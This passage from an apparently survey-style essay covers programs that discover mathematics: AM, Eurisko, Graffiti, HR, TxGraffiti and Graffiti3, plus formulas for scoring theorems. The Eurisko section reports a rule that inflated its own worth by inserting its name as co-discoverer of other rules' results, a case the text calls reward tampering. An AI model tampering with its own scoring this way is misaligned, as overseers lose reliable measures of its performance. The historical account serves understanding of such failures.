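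### From divisors to primes and Goldbach's conjecture

Lenat prints an edited record of how AM discovered prime numbers. AM had already turned equality into "has the same length as", used that to define numbers, and gone on to multiplication and divisors. Its first step toward the primes was to list the divisors of 26 numbers.

AM next applied a rule about extremes. If an operation turns one kind of thing into another, and the results have a natural order, AM should look at the things that give extreme results. Here that meant numbers with very few divisors. AM found no numbers with zero divisors, one with one divisor (1 itself), 24 with two and 11 with three. It saw no pattern in the numbers with two divisors. From those with three, it picked one at random, 49, and looked up what else 49 was an example of. 49 was listed under odd numbers and perfect squares, and the other ten were all perfect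 squares but not all odd.

AM then took the square roots of the numbers with three divisors, and every root had exactly two divisors. The converse also held. The pattern holds because, if p is prime, the divisors of p² are 1, p and p². AM had only observed the pattern, but it put the probability of a coincidence at less than one in a thousand and raised the worth of "numbers with two divisors" from 100 to 600. The user then told AM to call these numbers primes.

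A dozen tasks later, AM was listing the ways to write a number as a product. For 12, these are 12 itself, 2 × 6, 2 × 2 × 3 and 3 × 4. From this one case it proposed 13 patterns, two of which held in all 26 known examples. One was that the list always includes a product made only of primes. AM made this a new concept and soon found that the list never includes more than one such product, which is unique factorisation. Euler relied on it in his proof about the primes.

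AM gave primes a high score before it had found the best reason to value them. A neat but minor fact about squares raised the score, and because of that score AM returned to primes often enough to find something important. Interest seems to work roughly this way in research, which suggests that a measure can help guide a search even if it explains poorly why the result matters.

AM's verdict on its next conjecture is harder to defend. The program examined sums as it had products and found that every even number greater than 2 seemed to be the sum of two primes. This is Goldbach's conjecture, which dates from 1742. AM printed a warning that the conjecture would be "cute but useless" because it involves addition. The rule that created AM's concept of primes had attached a note predicting that useful conjectures about primes would involve multiplication or division.

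Lenat agreed with AM's low rating of Goldbach's conjecture, and few other theorems do depend on it. But number theorists developed powerful methods while trying to prove it, and AM could not take these into account because it had no notion of proof. The rule also made a conjecture's value depend on how AM had found the concept involved. If AM had found primes another way, the same rule might have rated Goldbach's conjecture differently.

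### What AM found and where it stalled

A typical run took about an hour of computing time and left AM with some 300 concepts. Lenat estimated that about 25 of the new concepts were winners, about 100 were acceptable and about 60 were losers. The winners included most of elementary arithmetic. AM reached multiplication in four different ways, and raised the concept's worth when the four turned out to be equivalent.

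AM's most original idea came from applying its rule about extremes to numbers with many divisors as well as those with very few. It looked at numbers with more divisors than any smaller number, such as 12. Lenat thought this was a waste of time compared with primes, but AM's rules kept producing reasons to continue, and when the program factored these numbers it found a regularity. Lenat worked out a small theory by hand and later learned that Srinivasa Ramanujan had defined the same numbers in 1915 and found the same regularity. The rules Lenat had written were a better guide to the value of these numbers than his own first reaction.

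Lenat counted two moments of insight in AM's work and about twenty times as many of "stupid misdirection". AM studied the set of even primes, which contains only 2. It invented an operation that checks whether two things are equal and then inserts the answer, "true" or "false", into a third thing. It composed composition with itself, then composed the result with itself, and continued until the names became unmanageable. At one point, combining the empty set with one concept after another kept giving the empty set, and AM's priorities shot up because its rules rewarded regular patterns, whether trivial or deep.

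Lenat stopped most of this by adding a rule against repetitive behaviour, which then had to be balanced against another rule that kept AM on its current topic. He describes the combined advice as carrying on with the same kind of thing, but not for too long. This is probably typical of writing value as rules: each patch addresses a failure that somebody has already seen, and it may conflict with an earlier rule that was there for a good reason.

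AM also missed a lot. It found the whole numbers that have no whole-number square root, but never came close to discovering fractions. It defined exponentiation as repeated multiplication, found no obvious properties and dropped it. Its performance got worse the further it moved from its starting concepts, and Lenat blamed this mainly on its inability to write good new heuristics. When AM created a concept, it could add little more than a stock rule that conjectures connecting the concept with its origins would be interesting, so it judged numbers by rules meant for objects in general.

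In *The Nature of Heuristics*, Lenat calls heuristics "compiled hindsight". People can write good rules for number theory because they know how number theory turned out, but nobody knows that about a field a program has just opened up. A discovery system therefore has the weakest guidance where its discoveries would be most original.

### How much of the interest came from the user

Colton and colleagues counted 43 rules in AM for judging how interesting a concept is, and found that 33 of them pass on interest from somewhere else. For example, a concept is interesting if it is closely related to a very interesting concept. This is reasonable, since mathematicians care more about a new idea if it bears on primes than if it bears on something obscure. But these rules can only spread interest that came from another source, such as the user.

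The user could interrupt AM to name a concept, which AM treated as a sign that the concept was interesting. The 33 rules then spread that interest to neighbouring concepts, and the theory grew around the named one. In the record of the primes, the user's two other names were "unique factorization conjecture" and "Goldbach's conjecture", which a person would choose after recognising famous mathematics in the output. The primes' worth had already risen to 600 when the user named them, so the naming did not create AM's interest in them. But it makes it hard to tell how much of the later development AM would have managed alone.

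Lenat describes all his reported runs as unguided, and says that a user who guided AM as well as possible could make it two or three times faster. But his listing of AM's best run shows some help from the user. AM has to prompt the user for a good way to compute square roots, and the user also supplies its methods for factoring numbers and finding their divisors. This help was with computing rather than with judging what was interesting, though AM used all three methods on its way to the primes. Lenat also admits that only a human developer completed AM's best ideas, as he did with the highly divisible numbers.

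### The dispute over why AM worked

AM became one of the best-known programs in artificial intelligence, and other researchers wanted to know exactly what it had demonstrated. Using AM as their example, Ritchie and Hanna (1984) argued in *AM: A Case Study in AI Methodology* that the field relied too much on large, impressive programs whose theoretical content nobody had stated clearly. They found AM's techniques obscure despite its performance, which left other researchers without a stable base to build on.

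The thesis contains clear support for this complaint. One of the 242 rules is just to examine a concept's examples for regularities, which is a large part of what a mathematician does. Lenat adds that the code behind it contains "a few special-purpose hacks and a few ultra-general hacks". The rule does not specify which regularities AM could detect, and therefore which conjectures it could make.

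Lenat agreed with the general point but wished that Ritchie and Hanna had chosen another program. He conceded that parts of the thesis were sloppy. He had also merged many of the 242 English rules when he programmed them, which left about 150 pieces of code, some of them very big. But he insisted that the agenda worked as he had described, and that the "hacks" contained knowledge about writing Lisp programs and no hints towards particular discoveries. Even so, the English rules only summarized the specification that AM ran, and they alone were not enough to reconstruct its criteria for what was interesting.

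The computer scientist Tom Dietterich later called AM a success for its behaviour but a methodological failure, because nobody had done the follow-up studies needed to explain that behaviour. Lenat and John Seely Brown did attempt an explanation in *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work* (1984). They start from Lenat's claim in *Theory Formation by Heuristic Search* (1983) that AM's power came from its large body of heuristics, but they conclude that much of it came from the programming language.

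AM stored the definition of each concept as a short program in Lisp, and it created new concepts by making small changes to these programs. The step from equality to numbers shows how well this could work. In simplified form, the definition of equal lists was:

*Two lists are equal if both are empty, or if their first members are equal and the rest of the two lists are equal.*

One of AM's rules for generalising a definition deletes one of two such checks. Without the check on first members, the definition becomes:

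*Two lists match if both are empty, or if the rest of the two lists match.*

The new test removes one member at a time from each list and succeeds if both lists run out together, so it tests whether they have the same length. A single deletion has turned equality into the basis of counting. The rule that led to this deletion made no reference to counting and was based only on equality being rare and the possibility that a looser test might be better.

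Lenat and Brown argue that the concepts of elementary mathematics have short definitions in Lisp, and that a small change to a short definition often gives another concept that makes sense. As AM built new concepts from earlier ones, the definitions grew longer, and a small change to a long one usually produces nonsense. This explains both AM's early success and its later decline without attributing much to its rules for judging interest, which did not have to be very selective as long as a good share of the candidates were worth keeping.

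Poincaré said that bad combinations never come to a good mathematician's mind. If Lenat and Brown are right, Lisp helped AM avoid bad combinations too, but only close to its starting point. Their diagnosis also makes it harder to judge a measure of interest by the discoveries it leads to, since a mediocre measure can look good when the candidates are good. A fairer test would apply several measures to the same set of candidates.

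### Eurisko

Lenat thought a lack of good heuristics had stopped AM, so he designed his next program, Eurisko, to explore heuristics as one more subject. Eurisko stored its heuristics in the same way as its other concepts, so it could define new ones, test them, and raise or lower their worth (Lenat, 1983).

Lenat had expected that changing heuristics the way AM had changed mathematical definitions would be straightforward, but it nearly always produced useless rules. A heuristic in Lisp was a long program, so it had the same problem as AM's later concepts. Lenat designed a new language that split each rule into many small slots, such as one for when the rule might be relevant and another for what it should add to the agenda. This made the pieces short again, and more of the changes made sense.

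Eurisko worked on mathematics and several other subjects, including chip design. Its best-known success came in a tournament for a game in which players design fleets of spaceships and fight battles with them. In 1981 and 1982, Lenat entered fleets he had developed with Eurisko, and won both times. He went through the results of its overnight runs, removing rules he thought were bad and rewarding ones he liked, and he gave himself about 60% of the credit for the win and Eurisko 40%. Unlike mathematics, the game also let Eurisko test its fleet designs against a result that did not depend on its own scores, because a simulated battle has a winner.

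The scores were less reliable when they depended on records that the rules could edit. Eurisko recorded which rules deserved credit for each valuable discovery and raised their worth. One of the first rules it wrote soon had nearly the highest possible worth, and Lenat could not see why at first. The rule was adding its own name to the list of discoverers whenever another rule produced a valuable conjecture.

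Eurisko's scoring did not penalize the rule for changing the record of credit. The record was a proxy for usefulness, and a rule could change it more easily than it could become useful. AI safety researchers would now call this reward tampering. It was hard to prevent because Eurisko's rules could change the program's own code, including any ordinary safeguard. Lenat eventually made a small part of the program that the rules could not change.

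Some of the many retellings of this story make Eurisko sound cunning. Lenat published the basic facts himself, but they rest on his word, since he was the one watching the program. In the journalist George Johnson's 1984 version, the rule looks for the concepts with the highest worth and writes its name into the slot for their creator. The two versions differ slightly in detail but agree on the mechanism, and neither requires the program to have had any idea of cheating. Eurisko kept changing its rules and favouring those with high scores, and one of the changes happened to affect the scoring.

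For decades, anyone checking such accounts had to rely on Lenat's descriptions. Colton and colleagues list several programs that reconstructed or extended AM, including Ken Haase's Cyrano and Wei-Min Shen's ARE. After Lenat died in 2023, enthusiasts found source code for both AM and Eurisko in the public archive of the Stanford AI laboratory's old computer. They have since got Eurisko running again on a revived version of Interlisp, the Lisp dialect Lenat used. Researchers can now read the code to see what AM's rule about regularities did, and rerun AM's search without a user to name the primes.

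## Filtering out trivial conjectures: Graffiti and HR

AM could define almost any concept, so it needed rules that could be used to judge all of them. In the mid-1980s the mathematician Siemion Fajtlowicz designed his program, Graffiti, for a much narrower task. Graffiti works mainly on graphs, which are networks of points joined by lines, and it conjectures only that some numerical property of a graph never exceeds another, or a sum of others. Fajtlowicz chose the properties himself. According to *Conjecture of TxGraffiti* (2021), Graffiti was the first program whose conjectures led to published mathematical research.

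Mathematicians call the points vertices, the lines edges and the numerical properties invariants. One invariant is the average distance between two vertices, where distance is the smallest number of edges on a route between them. Another is the independence number, the size of the largest set of vertices with no edge between any two of them. In a row of four vertices joined end to end, the distances between the six pairs of vertices are 1, 1, 1, 2, 2 and 3, so the average distance is 5/3, and the independence number is 2. Graffiti produced the conjecture that the average distance never exceeds the independence number in any graph that is in one piece, and Fan Chung proved it in 1988. Colton and colleagues point out that such bounds are useful because many invariants take a long time to compute.

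### Beagle and Echo

The first version of Graffiti compared invariants across a table of stored graphs and kept the inequalities that held for every graph. Most inequalities that pass this test are obvious, and Fajtlowicz wrote in 1988 that more than half of the program was for deleting trivial or uninteresting conjectures. His former student Ermelinda DeLaVina later reran the old code and recorded how much each filter removed (DeLaVina, *Some History of the Development of Graffiti*, 2003).

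With 19 invariants and 164 graphs, Graffiti found 52 inequalities. A simple filter then deleted any that followed from a chain of others, as a ≤ c follows from a ≤ b and b ≤ c. That left 23, and DeLaVina thought six of them were interesting.

The Beagle filter assumes that an inequality is more likely to be interesting if it relates different sorts of quantity. Graffiti stored the name of each invariant as a path in a family tree, and Beagle measured how far apart two invariants were in that tree. For example, the degree of a vertex is the number of edges that meet there. The minimum and maximum degree are at distance 2, and the inequality between them is obvious. When DeLaVina required a distance of at least 5, Beagle kept 10 of the 23 conjectures, including four of the six interesting ones, which raised the share of interesting conjectures from about a quarter to 40%. It dropped the other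 two interesting ones because the naming scheme happened to put their invariants at distance 4. At a minimum distance of 7 only one conjecture was left, and at 8 none were.

Echo filters conjectures about special classes of graphs. If a conjecture about triangle-free graphs, in which no three vertices are all joined to each other, also holds for every other stored graph, Echo rejects it because the restriction adds nothing. In one run, 63 inequalities held for the triangle-free graphs, and the chain filter and Echo together left three. Two were false, and the third compared two quantities that are obviously equal in every triangle-free graph. Echo kept the third because it does need the restriction, which is all that Echo tests.

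Much work remained after filtering in DeLaVina's largest run. She used 117 invariants, and 1,574 inequalities held for the stored triangle-free graphs. The chain filter cut these to 342, and Echo cut them to 94. She kept the 61 that were exact for at least nine graphs and tested them on about 22,500 small triangle-free graphs, which refuted 42. Of the 19 survivors, eight were trivially true and two were easy to prove. Fajtlowicz's student Shui-Tain Chen had already refuted one of the remaining nine in 1988.

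### The Dalmatian filter

In 1990 Fajtlowicz let Graffiti build more complicated formulas. He named this version Forever because it had no stopping rule. When DeLaVina reran it for about an hour, it produced 374 conjectures. Fajtlowicz soon replaced it with a version built around a new filter, Dalmatian. The user now picks one target invariant, and the program looks for bounds on it.

Larson and Van Cleemput, in *Automated Conjecturing I* (2017), reimplemented the filter and stated its two tests. An upper bound passes the truth test if it holds for every stored graph. It passes the significance test if, for at least one stored graph, it gives a strictly lower value than every bound the program has already accepted. Here is an example with three graphs:

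| | Graph 1 | Graph 2 | Graph 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target invariant | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Old bound A | 4 | 3 | 6 |
| Old bound B | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| Best old value | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| New bound C | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| New bound D | 4 | 4 | 6 |

C is worse than the best old value on the first two graphs, but the program keeps it because it is tighter on the third. D is also true of all three graphs, but it never beats the best old value, so the program rejects it.

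The program also drops old bounds that new ones make unnecessary. Suppose it next finds a bound E with the values 2, 6 and 7. B was the best bound only on graph 1, and E beats it there, so the program drops B. A, C and E remain. Each is exact on one of the graphs, so no further bound could improve on them and the program stops. Every bound on the list must be the best one for some graph, so the list can never be longer than the number of stored graphs. To get more conjectures, somebody has to add a graph, and the natural choice is a counterexample to a conjecture already on the list.

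Dalmatian removes most redundancy without a definition of "trivial", but it compares a bound only with what the program has stored. Larson and Van Cleemput used their version to find upper bounds on the domination number, the smallest number of vertices such that every other vertex is joined to one of them. With four graphs stored, the program conjectured that the domination number never exceeds the matching number, the largest number of edges that share no endpoints. The bound was exact on all four graphs, so the program stopped. The conjecture is true, but it was already known and is not hard to prove. When they removed the matching number from the list of invariants, the program made three other conjectures, of which two were known and one was false.

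Their remedy is to store known theorems as bounds the program has already accepted, so that a new conjecture must give a better bound than all of them on at least one graph. This addresses novelty, but they think the only test of value is to ask mathematicians how the result bears on existing questions.

### Programs that also invented concepts

Graffiti combined invariants that people had given it, but other programs, like AM, were built to invent concepts. Susan Epstein's GT (1987) stored each type of graph as a recipe consisting of starting graphs, a way of enlarging them and constraints on the enlargement. To make a star, it started with one vertex and kept joining new vertices to it. The recipes could generate examples and support proofs. One of GT's conjectures was that trees are exactly the connected graphs with no cycles.

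HR, which Simon Colton and colleagues named after Hardy and Ramanujan, stores each concept as a table of examples and makes new tables from old ones with ten production rules. For example, HR can start with a table that pairs every whole number with each of its divisors. One rule counts the rows for each number, which gives 1, 2, 2, 3, 2 and 4 for the numbers 1 to 6. Another keeps the numbers whose count is 2, which are the primes. A third takes everything missing from a table, so applying it to the table of primes gives the numbers that are not prime.

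A single table can often produce about 20 new ones, and any two tables can be combined, so HR has to choose what to build on. It picks the concept with the highest weighted sum of several measures, and the user sets the weights. The parsimony score is higher for smaller tables, the novelty score is higher if few other concepts sort the examples into the same groups, and the complexity score, despite its name, is higher for concepts built from fewer earlier concepts. Tsoukalas, Saha and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Interestingness in Automated Mathematical Theory Formation*, extend HR's production rules and learn the measure instead of writing it by hand.

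When two tables match, HR conjectures that the concepts are equivalent. In group theory, it found that the only element with a × a = a was always the identity, which leaves everything unchanged under multiplication. It sent this conjecture to Otter, a theorem prover, which proved it easily (multiply both sides by the inverse of a). When Otter fails, HR runs another program, MACE, to look for a counterexample. If MACE finds one, HR adds it to its tables and recalculates the measures, so the counterexample improves the evidence for later conjectures.

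HR also scores how surprising an equivalence is by taking all the earlier concepts used to build either side and calculating the fraction used in only one. If the two sides use six earlier concepts in total and share one, the score is 5/6. Like Beagle's distance, this measures how different two definitions look, which is not always how surprising a mathematician would find the result.

The user can also give HR a task. Colton and colleagues asked for a function that tells apart all the groups with up to six elements, and HR found one that counts the triples (a, b, c) with a × b = c and b × c = a. The function gives a different number for each of the eight groups. The two groups with four elements, for example, get 8 and 16.

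### Six criteria and how programs use them

Colton and colleagues compared AM, GT, Graffiti, HR and a geometry program by Rajiv Bagai and colleagues, and found six kinds of reason for calling a concept or conjecture interesting:

- Plausibility: none of the stored examples refutes the conjecture.
- Novelty: it does not repeat an earlier result or follow easily from one.
- Surprisingness: it is not a logical truism, and preferably it connects unlike concepts. The mathematician John Conway's test for a good conjecture was that "it should be outrageous."
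- Applicability: the share of stored examples that the concept or conjecture covers.
- Comprehensibility: a person can understand it, although a conjecture should still take some work to prove.
- Utility: it does something the user asked for, such as giving a bound on a chosen invariant.

A list like this is not yet a specification, because a designer who measures applicability must still decide whether more of it is better. AM rated a concept as dull if it kept finding few examples of it, and GT discarded such concepts. HR's parsimony measure favours small tables, and so rewards having few examples. Both choices are reasonable, since a concept with few examples gives a program little to study, but a small table gives a short description and helps keep the search under control. Colton and colleagues point out that one program could rate the even primes interesting because 2 is provably the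 only one, and another could rate them dull for the same reason.

The stage at which a program applies a measure also matters. A measure can prune the output, direct the search towards promising concepts, or define the search so that some concepts never come up. HR's complexity measure at first hid complicated results from the user, then helped to choose which concepts to build on, and finally became a limit on how many steps a construction could have. Such a limit saves the most computing time, but nobody sees what it excludes. A strict one could easily rule out a concept like the Legendre symbol, which looks contrived until people have used it for a while.

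Colton and colleagues also distinguish immediate measures, which give a fixed score when a concept or conjecture first appears, from evolving ones, which change as the theory grows. HR's surprisingness score is immediate, while its novelty score evolves because a way of sorting the examples becomes less novel each time another concept produces it. Dalmatian's verdicts also evolve, and Graffiti keeps the bounds it has dropped in case someone refutes the bounds that replaced them. Immediate scores are crude, but a program needs some score at the start, when it has little other information. Colton and colleagues suggest that Fermat's Last Theorem could have ended up in a textbook appendix if it had been easier to prove, and no program could have determined that difficulty from the statement.

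### How much people had already chosen

By 2000, more than 60 papers had investigated Graffiti's conjectures, and a few years later DeLaVina put the number at about 80. Their authors included Paul Erdős and László Lovász. HR had found 14 interesting number sequences that were missing from the main encyclopedia of integer sequences. One of them, the numbers that are divisible by their own number of divisors (12 has six), turned out to date from 1990, and the rest were probably new. HR also found theorems about its sequences. For example, if the sum of a number's divisors is prime, then the count of its divisors is also prime, as with 16, which has five divisors that sum to 31.

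Graffiti clearly had the larger effect on mathematics, but it also had more help. Fajtlowicz gave it invariants that graph theorists already cared about, so almost any inequality that was true, new and hard to prove would interest some of them. He also removed easily proved conjectures and sent promising ones to people who might work on them. When DeLaVina repeated his old selection procedure, she discarded the known and trivial conjectures from a list of 115 and sent him the remaining 92. He marked five within half an hour. The number of papers therefore reflects Fajtlowicz's taste and energy as well as the filters.

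In one of its best-known results, Graffiti found a use for the residue, an invariant that Fajtlowicz had invented. The computation starts with a graph's degrees, listed from largest to smallest. Each step deletes the first number, d, subtracts 1 from each of the next d numbers, and sorts the list again. When only zeros are left, the residue is the number of zeros. For the row of four vertices, the list goes from 2, 2, 1, 1 to 1, 1, 0 and then to 0, 0, so the residue is 2. Graffiti conjectured that the residue never exceeds the independence number, and Odile Favaron, Maryvonne Mahéo and Jean-François Saclé proved it in 1991.

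Larson and Van Cleemput argue that the people running such a program don't need to be experts. They produced conjectures in fields they did not know, using invariants found by paging through textbooks. But an invariant usually gets into a textbook because experts found it useful, so the program still depends on their earlier judgement. HR is better evidence that a program can do without such help, since it can start from little more than the axioms of a subject, but its contribution was much smaller. I would not put much weight on the comparison, because the two programs differ in so many other ways. A better test would be to give the Dalmatian filter invariants invented by a machine and see whether graph theorists wanted any of the resulting conjectures.

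### TxGraffiti and Graffiti3

Randy Davila's program TxGraffiti keeps the table of graphs but calculates its bounds instead of trying formulas one by one. It picks a target invariant f and another invariant g, then uses linear optimisation to find the linear function of g that is at least f on every stored graph and has the smallest total gap from f. Suppose f is 2, 3 and 4 on three graphs, as before, and g is 1, 3 and 4. The best bound is f ≤ (2/3)g + 4/3, which is exact on the first and third graphs. TxGraffiti ranks its conjectures by touch number, the number of graphs on which a bound is exact. A version of the Dalmatian filter then removes redundant bounds.

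TxGraffiti conjectured that the independence number never exceeds the matching number in a regular graph, one where every vertex has the same degree r (and r is at least 1). Davila held the conjecture back at first because he thought it was probably trivial or already known, but it became a published theorem. The proof is short. Take any independent set. Any k of its vertices have rk edges leading out of the set, and each vertex outside is on at most r of these edges, so the k vertices have at least k neighbours between them. By Hall's theorem, every vertex in the set can then be paired with a different neighbour, and these pairs form a matching as large as the set. A filter that rejected statements with short proofs would have rejected this conjecture. *In Reverie Together* (Davila, Brimkov and Pepper, 2025) lists four much harder conjectures that had been neither proved nor disproved despite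 extensive effort.

TxGraffiti's successor, *Graffiti3* (2026), is designed to build a small library of conjectures within a fixed budget, so it selects statements for simplicity as well as for what they add. It works on any table of objects and numbers, and its developers have tried it on groups, knots and shapes from string theory. They also proved two of its conjectures about whole numbers with no repeated prime factor.

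In *Graffiti3Loop* (2026), Hu, Douglas and colleagues translated 330 machine-made graph conjectures into Lean and tried to settle them with AI tools and some human guidance. Lean accepted 17 proofs and 25 disproofs, and computer searches found counterexamples to another 85. So at least a third of the conjectures were false, even though they had passed the generator's own checks. The other 203 are still open and probably true.

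People are also using AI tools to settle conjectures on the older lists. Ferudun's 2026 paper *Three Graffiti.pc Conjectures on Largest Induced Trees* proves three conjectures made by Graffiti.pc, DeLaVina's successor to Graffiti. *Lean-Certified Infinite Counterexamples to Written on the Wall II Conjecture 194* describes how Beeley used OpenAI's Codex to help refute another with an infinite family of counterexamples. Graffiti's conjectures were appealing partly because they were hard to settle, and that will probably matter less as settling them becomes easier.

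The most ambitious filtering so far is in Pastorek (2026), *AutoGraphForge*, which builds on Graffiti3. It uses 59 invariants from a software library that Davila (2025) describes in *GraphCalc*, and compares each new conjecture with 559 known relations. The program rejects a conjecture if some weighted average of known bounds is at least as tight. For example, f ≤ (a + b)/2 adds nothing if f ≤ a and f ≤ b are already known. The program then looks for counterexamples among about 348,000 graphs and runs further searches for new ones.

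After several rounds, 6,522 conjectures were left. They include some that Pastorek proved by hand and considers nontrivial, but he says the pipeline has not yet eliminated trivial conjectures. Its novelty filter can detect a conjecture that follows by simple algebra from the relations on its list, but not one that a graph theorist would prove in two lines by some other argument, or one that is new and difficult but that nobody has a reason to want.

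## Scoring results by compression and proof length

Pastorek's pipeline relies on a list of known relations between graph invariants, and AM, Graffiti and HR also relied on judgements that people had written down in advance. Another approach uses only the length of a theorem's statement, the length of its proof and which other results the proof uses. A formal library contains all of this information, so a program can apply one formula to every theorem in it, whether the theorem concerns graphs or algebraic geometry. Mathematicians often praise short statements with hard proofs, and lemmas that everybody needs. Both qualities are easy to turn into scores, but the two scores can rank the same theorems completely differently.

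### Efficiency

A user who cites a theorem writes down its statement and skips its proof, which saves the most when the statement is short and the proof is long. Barkeshli and colleagues turn this into a possible measure of importance. They write l(P) for the length of a statement P, and they measure a proof by adding up the lengths of all the statements in it. The smallest total over all proofs of P is m(P), the proof complexity of P. The efficiency of P is then

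E(P) = m(P) / l(P).

For example, suppose P is 10 symbols long, and its best proof passes through statements of 30, 60 and 40 symbols before reaching P. Then m(P) = 30 + 60 + 40 + 10 = 140, and the efficiency is 140/10 = 14. Barkeshli and colleagues picture mathematics as a willow tree in which height represents the length of a statement. An efficient theorem is a leaf near the ground that you can reach only by climbing the high branches and coming back down.

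No program can compute m(P) for every statement P. Such a program would also determine which statements have proofs, and Alonzo Church and Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no program can do that. If a proof of P is already known, a program could check whether any shorter string of symbols also proves P, but computing time is an obstacle because the number of strings grows exponentially with their length.

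Since a program can only take the minimum over proofs that somebody has explored, the score changes as the library grows. Suppose a 10-symbol theorem has a proof complexity of 400, which gives it an efficiency of 40. Most of the proof establishes a useful lemma, which somebody then adds to the library. If the rest of the proof, including the citation, has a complexity of 40, the theorem's efficiency drops to 4.

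Measuring every proof from the axioms would avoid this, but it creates a worse problem. Fermat's Last Theorem for one enormous exponent, for example, probably has no proof from the axioms that is much shorter than a proof of the whole theorem, so it would score about as well. If proofs are instead measured from a library that already contains the whole theorem, the special case takes one step and scores close to nothing, which seems right.

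### Counting work instead of length

Barkeshli and colleagues also consider replacing both lengths with Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that prints a given string. This would remove the effect of padding, since a short program can print a very long repetitive text. But a program can also find a proof of any theorem P by listing all proofs in order until one ends in P. That program contains only P and the search instructions, so the simplest proof of P never has a much higher Kolmogorov complexity than P itself. The ratio of the two complexities is therefore close to 1 for every theorem whose statement is long compared with the search instructions, so it can't separate deep theorems of this kind from trivial ones.

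Logical depth, which the physicist Charles Bennett proposed in 1988, does not have this defect. It is the time that the shortest program, or one nearly as short, takes to produce a string. A million zeros are shallow because a short program prints them quickly. A million random digits are also shallow, because a program can only copy them out. A string is deep if it has a short description but takes a long computation to produce, and brute-force proof search is that kind of computation. Barkeshli and colleagues think logical depth is an attractive replacement for m, but less so for l.

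Logical depth still gives credit for routine work. A short program takes a very long time to compute a very remote digit of π, so this pointless result would again score well, and a system could raise the score without limit by choosing a more remote digit.

### Theorems that shorten other proofs

A theorem's own proof may matter less than how the theorem helps with other proofs. *Machine Learning and Information Theory Concepts Towards an AI Mathematician* (Bengio and Whitammer, 2024; cited in later papers as Bengio and Malkin) looks for an objective that could train a machine to make discoveries without people labelling theorems as interesting. It starts from the idea that machine learning works by compression. An image generator, for instance, compresses an endless variety of plausible pictures into a finite set of numbers. The paper suggests that a good library of theorems similarly compresses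 the set of all provable statements.

They judge a library by its size and by how many statements can be proved from it within, say, k steps. A new theorem is useful if adding it brings many more statements within reach without making the library much bigger. This works well in two cases that simpler measures handle badly. The first is a giant theorem that joins a hundred others with "and". It is about as long as the hundred together, so storing it in their place saves nothing. The second is what they call an "ugly variant" of a known theorem. If the variant is no shorter and proves nothing extra, there is no reason to prefer it and even less reason to store both.

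"Many" is hard to define here because infinitely many statements are provable, and nearly any theorem is one step away from infinitely many of them, such as all the ways of joining it to another statement. To compare two libraries, somebody has to decide how much each provable statement counts. Pointless statements dominate if all statements of a given length count equally, and the formula still depends on human judgement if only the statements people care about count. Barkeshli and colleagues face the same problem in counting a theorem's connections. They suggest giving less weight to more complex statements, but the number of statements grows so fast with complexity that they doubt any such weighting would differ much from ignoring everything beyond a fixed size.

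Bengio and Whitammer also suggest an easier test, which is to train a learner on the library and measure how well it guesses which unseen statements have proofs. A better library should produce better guesses, and researchers could run the test on a held-out part of Mathlib. But the result also depends on which statements they use.

Bengio and Whitammer infer from the same ideas that useful theorems tend to be surprising, because a learner gains most from results it could not predict. Surprise is a weaker guide than compression. A learner can do little better than guess whether some remote digit of π is even, but the answer doesn't help with anything else. They present surprise only as a heuristic. They accept that the full objective would take too much computation, and suggest that how often and in what way proofs use a theorem may be a good enough substitute.

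### Two scores that rank results in opposite orders

Gangloff gives an exact formula for this kind of usefulness, called compression gain. Suppose several proofs in a library use a theorem. Without the theorem, each of them would have to include its proof, at a total cost of uses × proof length. With the theorem, the library contains the proof once and the statement once. The difference is

compression gain = (uses − 1) × proof length − statement length.

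Gangloff adds that a result with no uses lengthens the library only by its statement, so the first term is zero. The formula counts a citation as having zero length, which is a reasonable simplification when proofs are much longer than citations.

The table covers three invented results. A is a solid theorem used in five later proofs. B is a routine computation used in one later proof. C is a short classic used in 40 proofs. The table also gives the proof-to-statement ratio, which is efficiency calculated from the library's proof instead of the best possible proof.

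| Result | Statement length | Proof length | Uses | Proof-to-statement ratio | Compression gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, a solid theorem | 20 | 300 | 5 | 15 | 1,180 |
| B, a routine computation | 10 | 5,000 | 1 | 500 | −10 |
| C, a short classic | 15 | 60 | 40 | 4 | 2,325 |

The ratio ranks B first, then A, then C, and compression gain reverses that order. Most mathematicians would probably prefer the second ranking, but compression gain is also fragile. If one more proof uses B, a routine computation, its gain jumps from −10 to 4,990 and it tops both rankings. Both scores also fall when somebody finds a shorter proof of a theorem, although mathematicians usually think better of the theorem when that happens. If C's proof shrinks from 60 to 30, its gain falls to 1,155, just below A's.

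The number of uses depends on how people organise the library. Suppose a contributor adds a more convenient version of A, proves it from A in one line and changes the five later proofs to cite the new version. A now has one use, and its gain drops from 1,180 to −20. A program that deleted results with negative gain would delete A, even though all five proofs still depend on it.

A system can calculate the ratio as soon as it has a proof, but compression gain is low for every new result because nothing uses it yet. A discovery system can therefore use the ratio when it first decides what to store, but the gain helps only later, when the system might reconsider. Gangloff gives the example of a reformulation that adds no new fact but shortens many later proofs, which makes it valuable without being novel. Such a result is often easy to prove, and then the ratio undervalues it too.

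Patel, Rammal, Hayat, Munos and Kempe rely on the ratio alone in *Learning to discover interesting mathematics* (2026). According to Gangloff, they check it against how much each theorem allows the library to be compressed. There is some reason to expect the two measures to agree in a human-curated library, since both rise with proof length and people seldom store routine computations like B. Nothing similar keeps such computations out of a library that a machine fills by itself. Patel and colleagues also observe, according to Gangloff, that the ratio does not reward a theorem for connecting distant subfields.

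### What it costs to have more theorems

Compression gain counts the symbols needed to store a result, but a large library also slows proof search. Barkeshli and colleagues estimate that finding a proof of D steps, with b choices at each step, takes roughly b^D search steps. Adding a lemma lowers D for some proofs, but it also raises b because the lemma is one more option to try at every step.

If a prover has 20 choices at each step and needs a proof of 10 steps, there are 20¹⁰, or about 10 trillion, possibilities. Adding five good lemmas that halve the length of the proof reduces this to 25⁵, or about 10 million. But if the system stored 1,000 lemmas to find those five, there would be 1,020⁵ possibilities, more than 100 times as many as with no lemmas. Real provers narrow the choices with rules of thumb and learned guesses, so the harm would be smaller. Still, a lemma with a small positive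 gain could easily make the system worse at proving theorems.

This is a good reason to store few results, and it fits Bengio and Whitammer's preference for a small library. It also makes a lemma's value depend on the prover. A prover that is good at ignoring irrelevant lemmas can work with a bigger library, while a strong enough prover may not need many of the lemmas that people need. Barkeshli and colleagues suggest that a superhuman AI mathematician might be satisfied with a two-page explanation of Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem.

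### Which proof the program measures

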